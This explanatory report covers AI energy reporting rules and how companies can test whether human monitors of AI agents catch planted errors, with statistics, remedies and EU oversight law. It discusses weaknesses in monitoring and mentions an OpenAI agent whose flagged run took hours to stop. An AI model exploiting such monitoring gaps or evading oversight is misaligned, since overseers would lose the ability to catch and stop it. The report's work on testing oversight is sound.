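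### Reporting duties

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The reports include figures such as total energy and water use, reuse of waste heat and use of renewable energy, but they don't separate AI from other computing. The database mainly publishes combined figures, so residents can't necessarily look up a particular data centre.

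Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give it to regulators on request. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the amount of computing they used. Those whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and some open-source models are exempt. The requirement is better suited to measuring a single training run than the billions of requests that follow, and the public doesn't automatically see the figure.

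A California law, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions starting in 2026, and emissions from their suppliers and customers starting in 2027. Business groups have challenged it in court. The law covers the largest AI companies, but a company-wide carbon total doesn't show how much came from AI, and the law doesn't require figures for water or local air pollution.

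None of these duties would have let an engineer find out how much energy an agent's job used, or a Southaven resident find out what was in the air that morning. Of the companies Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published figures for a single request, and they did so voluntarily. A company that buys AI services can ask in its contract for energy and water figures, along with what those figures count and where the computers run.

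### Whether metering reduces the total

Elsworth and colleagues argue that broad measurements encourage companies to improve the whole system. This is plausible, because a team judged only on its accelerators gains nothing by switching off idle machines. Google attributes most of its 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt to better models, which cut it by a factor of 23, and a further factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. This shows that large savings were possible, but it doesn't show that measurement caused them. Google also had a financial reason to use less electricity, and there was no comparison with a similar company that didn't measure.

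Total energy use equals the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task, so it can grow even as each task becomes more efficient. The IEA says that the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have grown about 15-fold, but people also moved to more demanding tasks, such as making videos and running agents.

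The Climate Brink calls this the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use much more of it. Efficiency may not have caused all the growth in AI use, because AI also became more capable and companies spent heavily on promoting it. But added use seems especially likely to offset the savings while customers are waiting for computing power. An engineer who stops a runaway job frees the machines for somebody else's job, so the data centre may do more useful work without using less electricity.

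The move from chat to agents could affect energy use more than any saving on a single answer. Bahi calculates that a billion chat messages a day would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power. If a billion people each sent 20 messages and gave agents ten tasks a day, this would take about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are likely to draw on average in 2026. The second figure is an illustration based on one heavy user's agents, but it shows how total energy use could rise even as each chat prompt uses less.

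Metering is therefore useful mainly because it makes limits on total resource use and pollution enforceable. A company can give each team a yearly energy allowance and each site a water limit, and a regulator can cap a power plant's emissions. If a team with an allowance of 100,000 kWh halves the energy each job needs, it can run twice as many jobs, but it has to ask for a larger allowance to run three times as many.

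## Testing whether the monitors catch errors

A company usually can't tell from its records how many errors its monitors miss, because a missed error looks the same as a correct decision. It can estimate the share they miss by planting errors among the normal work and counting how many the monitors catch.

Airports already test their baggage screeners with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener about it afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

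AI companies have tested their software this way more than they have tested their staff. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say that their employer, Apollo Research, planted failures in agents' records to test Anthropic's auto mode and a similar check in OpenAI's Codex. They say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what such checks flag. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

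### A test procedure

Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's payments to suppliers, and accountants review each payment before the bank sends it. The company could test the accountants as follows:

1. List the harms they should catch, such as a payment to the wrong account, a duplicate payment, a price above the contract and a missing refund.
2. Create several examples of each, from obvious to subtle.
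3. Make the examples safe. The bank connection should reject every test payment whatever the accountant decides, and somebody outside the team should keep a list of them.
4. Mix them randomly into the normal work. The accountants should know that the company runs tests, but not which payments are tests.
5. Record how many planted errors they catch, how many correct payments they wrongly stop, and how long each stop takes.
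6. Repeat the test on different shifts, at different workloads, and with new and experienced staff.

The share of planted errors that monitors catch can depend on how hard the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If a company planted only large errors, its score would overstate how well its monitors catch errors.

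Some planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Litvak tested AI reviewers, but people may well miss omissions too, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Some planted errors should also come without any warning from the system, because EDPS cautions against assuming that software will recognise an unusual case and hand it to a person.

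The company can test the whole arrangement by planting errors at the start, before any automated check, or test only the accountants by planting errors in their queue. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing the whole arrangement, because people are the last chance to catch whatever the software misses. But if the automated check catches nearly everything, few planted errors will reach the accountants to test whether they notice what it missed, so a company probably needs both kinds of test.

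#### Timing the stop

A test should measure the time from the AI's action until the harm stops. For a payment, the harm stops when the bank confirms the cancellation, which may be well after the accountant clicks "reject". Pistillo and colleagues split this time into the intervals from action to flag, flag to review, and review to repair. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. A company that timed only the first response would have recorded at most 18 minutes.

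The test should also include a surge of flags. Staff who reviewed 50 cases a week, as Anthropic's researchers do, would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from an incident. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, and the test would show how much faster.

#### Making the test realistic

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

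Monitors can do much worse in less artificial tests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mention an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. They caught under 30%, far below the 88% above, though the undercover testers may also have hidden their items better than the software does.

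Planting errors also makes them more common, which helps people find them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people went from missing 10% of targets to missing 30% or 40% only because targets became rare. If an accountant reviews 200 payments a day and one in 2,000 is wrong, they see a real error about every ten days. Adding five planted errors a day makes errors about 50 times as common. The accountant's score would then be a poor measure of how well they catch errors on a normal day without tests. The company can avoid this problem by permanently planting errors at the same rate, as airports do, so that the accountant always works under the test conditions.

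### What the numbers can show

If accountants catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate in the test is 80%, but a different 100 errors would probably have given a slightly different rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

| Planted errors caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
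|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the range of uncertainty takes about four times as many planted errors, so a company that divides 100 errors among five shifts learns very little about each shift. If monitors catch 80% of errors on the day shift and 60% on the night shift, the company would need to plant about 80 errors on each shift to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

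These ranges assume that each result is independent, but results from the same person tend to be similar. To allow for this, the company can divide the number of planted errors by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of errors each person reviews and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If five accountants each review 20 planted errors and *r* is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 100 errors provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. The range for an 80% detection rate then widens to about 64% to 90%. Spreading the same errors over 50 accountants would avoid most of this loss.

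A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the monitors miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch all 60 planted errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if they do catch all 60, the company can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. After a perfect score, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

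#### Rare catastrophic errors

By the same approximation, accountants would have to catch about 30,000 planted errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one catastrophic error in 10,000. At five planted errors per working day, the test would take about 24 years. The company would have replaced the AI model and most of the accountants long before then, so the early results would describe an arrangement that no longer existed.

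Even a test that long would cover only the errors somebody thought to plant. A payment error that could bankrupt the company might involve a combination of events nobody had imagined, and reviewers who catch duplicate invoices may not recognise it.

The detection rate also doesn't show how often such errors occur. Suppose the agent makes a million payments a year, one in 100,000 would be catastrophic, and accountants miss 5% of those. A catastrophic payment would then get through about every two years. If only one in ten million were catastrophic, one would get through about every 200 years. The test measures the 5%, but a company that has never had a catastrophic error has little evidence about which error rate is more accurate. It therefore needs a limit that works even when the accountants miss something, such as a maximum payment that the bank enforces.

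### Approval rates, signatures, certificates and confidence

Companies often use easier measures to show that their monitoring works, but these say little about how many errors monitors catch.

A high approval rate, such as Claude Code users' 97%, may just mean that the work is good, and a low one isn't clear evidence of care. Yu and colleagues studied 400 code reviewers, of whom 52 never approved anything and five approved everything, but these counts don't measure how many defects the reviewers found.

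A signature shows that somebody completed a step, but not what they saw or understood. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a plain log may satisfy part of the EU AI Act's duty to record what a system does, yet fail to show that anyone could have overseen it effectively. For the payment agent, a useful record would link the accountant's decision to the invoice, bank details and warnings that were on the screen. Timestamps can help expose poor review, such as an accountant approving 40 complicated payments in a minute. But a longer review isn't necessarily a good one, because the accountant may have spent ten minutes on the wrong detail.

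Training certificates are weak evidence that monitors catch errors, because they only show that someone completed a course or passed a test, often under better conditions than at work. Airport screeners must be certified, but those at the European airport missed 12% of planted images. Reviewers' confidence is also weak evidence, since programmers who left silent errors in code were usually confident that the code was correct.

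### Remedies and the evidence for them

Planted errors can improve monitoring as well as measure it, and this remedy has some of the clearest experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added either planted targets throughout the task or a short block in which half the displays had a target, with feedback on all the added displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

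In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A company should therefore plant every kind of error it wants its accountants to catch. If it plants only duplicate payments, they may get better at finding duplicates but no better at noticing a changed bank account.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly or having them search in pairs didn't help.

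Feedback on every case can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed more road hazards when the hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. When nearly every case is harmless, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become more reluctant to report anything. Telling accountants about planted errors they missed is probably more useful than confirming every correct approval.

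#### Breaks, rotation and workload

The laboratory evidence for regular breaks doesn't apply to every kind of review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed breast scans from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. As the experts read 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, their cancer detection didn't fall. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

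The researchers also cite a study in which baggage screeners caught as many planted threats when they could choose to work for up to 60 minutes as when they worked for 20. But a Norwegian study of breast screening found that as a session went on, the number of cancers detected fell slightly and false alarms fell more. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* likewise reports that research on how long people should work without a break often appears contradictory.

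The English experts could stop when they felt tired, which may explain part of the result. An accountant with a queue of payments can do the same. A person watching an AI agent live can't control how fast events arrive, so Mackworth's experiments are probably a better guide to that job. A company could use planted errors to test whether compulsory breaks help its staff.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Both ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test either. The evidence for workload limits is mixed. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but Yan's participants did no better when software cut their prompts from 18 to 10. A limit may prevent severe overload without making a moderately busy person more careful.

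#### Judging first and second reviewers

Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, as the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did. That study tested a whole screening arrangement, so it can't show how much the order of reading helped. In *EduPanel*, experts rarely revised their ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. People who have already committed to an answer may resist bad advice partly because they resist all advice. If so, judging first would also lose some of the benefit of the AI's good advice.

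Experiments on second reviewers also conflict. Becker and colleagues cite one in which adding a second reviewer reduced the number of rare targets missed, and another in which it made no difference. If two accountants each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But if one error in ten is invisible on the screen they both use, they can't catch more than 90%. To catch the rest, the second accountant needs different information, such as the supplier's original contract.

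#### Practice without AI and stop drills

Bainbridge argued for regular practice without automation. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates suggests why this could matter, but the study of those doctors didn't test whether practice prevents the loss of skill. A company could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers to do a few cases without AI each week, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

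The case for stop drills also comes mainly from incidents. OpenAI's 2.5-hour delay and the confusion in Enbridge's control room both suggest that people should practise stopping a system before they need to. A drill can reveal that a password has expired or that nobody knows who may disconnect the agent. Such problems are worth fixing even without proof that drills make people faster. The drill should end with a completed stop, in a copy of the system if stopping the real one would cause harm.

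### What EU law requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs.

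The duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028.

#### Who has to fix automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 of the Act because it requires providers to enable monitors to "remain aware" of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. In a study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

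Many causes of the bias are also outside the provider's control. A company that sells hiring software can change the screen and write instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must review each hour. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 plausibly requires deployers to address the causes they control, because "necessary" training and support should reflect the risk named in Article 14. An employer could dispute that interpretation.

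Providers might try to meet the duty just by displaying a warning. They could also encourage monitors to override the AI too often, since the Act doesn't mention the opposite bias, excessive distrust of algorithms. The extra mistakes would then harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which Laux and Ruschemeier interpret to mean that the measures must actually work. Planted-error tests are valuable under this interpretation, although the article doesn't specifically require them.

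Some systems in high-risk fields can avoid the high-risk category, and therefore these duties, if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only support a human assessment. No authority has to check this judgement beforehand, and a person may still follow such a system too readily.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies were still drafting them in July 2025, when Laux and Ruschemeier published their analysis. The two scholars want the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* advises companies to check the EU's Official Journal and the European Commission's current materials before relying on any date or requirement. A company can start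 measuring detection rates without waiting for a standard or Commission guidance.

#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

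Having a person approve an automated result doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's highest court looked at whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, such a decision can count as automated even if the lender's employee has real power to decide. A company could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

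The EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the software. A lender could plant errors to find out how much its employees depend on a score. If they approve nearly every applicant with a falsely high score, despite clear evidence in the file that the score is wrong, the lender would struggle to argue that they decide independently.

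### Documenting the arrangement

The first part of the template from Gaube and colleagues covers the work being monitored: the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The second covers the purpose, tools, staff and organisation of the monitoring itself. The third covers how monitors watch the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. The company completes the second and third parts separately for monitors who check individual outputs, those who look for patterns and those who enforce the law.

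*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers more specific questions for employers preparing to comply with Article 14, including whether more than one person reviews each case, what the design does to reduce automation bias, and whether reviewers' disagreements with the AI lead to updates.

The answers are useful only if somebody can check them. For the payment agent, the document might improve like this:

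| Subject | Vague entry | Entry that somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Prevent payment errors | Stop payments to accounts that aren't on the approved supplier list |
| Person | Finance team | Duty accountant, with a named deputy after 6 p.m. |
| Information | Reviews payments | Sees the invoice, contract price and any recent change of bank details |
| Authority | Can escalate concerns | Can freeze the agent's bank access without asking a manager |
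| Time | Responds promptly | Completes a freeze within ten minutes; the slowest in the last drill took 14 |
| Evidence | Staff have completed training | Caught 80 of 100 planted errors in September and wrongly stopped 2% of correct payments |

The entry on time shows a failure because the slowest freeze took 14 minutes, four more than the limit. The company has to speed up the freeze, restrict what the agent can do in 14 minutes, or justify a longer limit. It should also record the date and the version of the AI model with each test result, because an update can introduce errors that the accountants have never seen. After a major update, the company should repeat the test before relying on the old detection rate.
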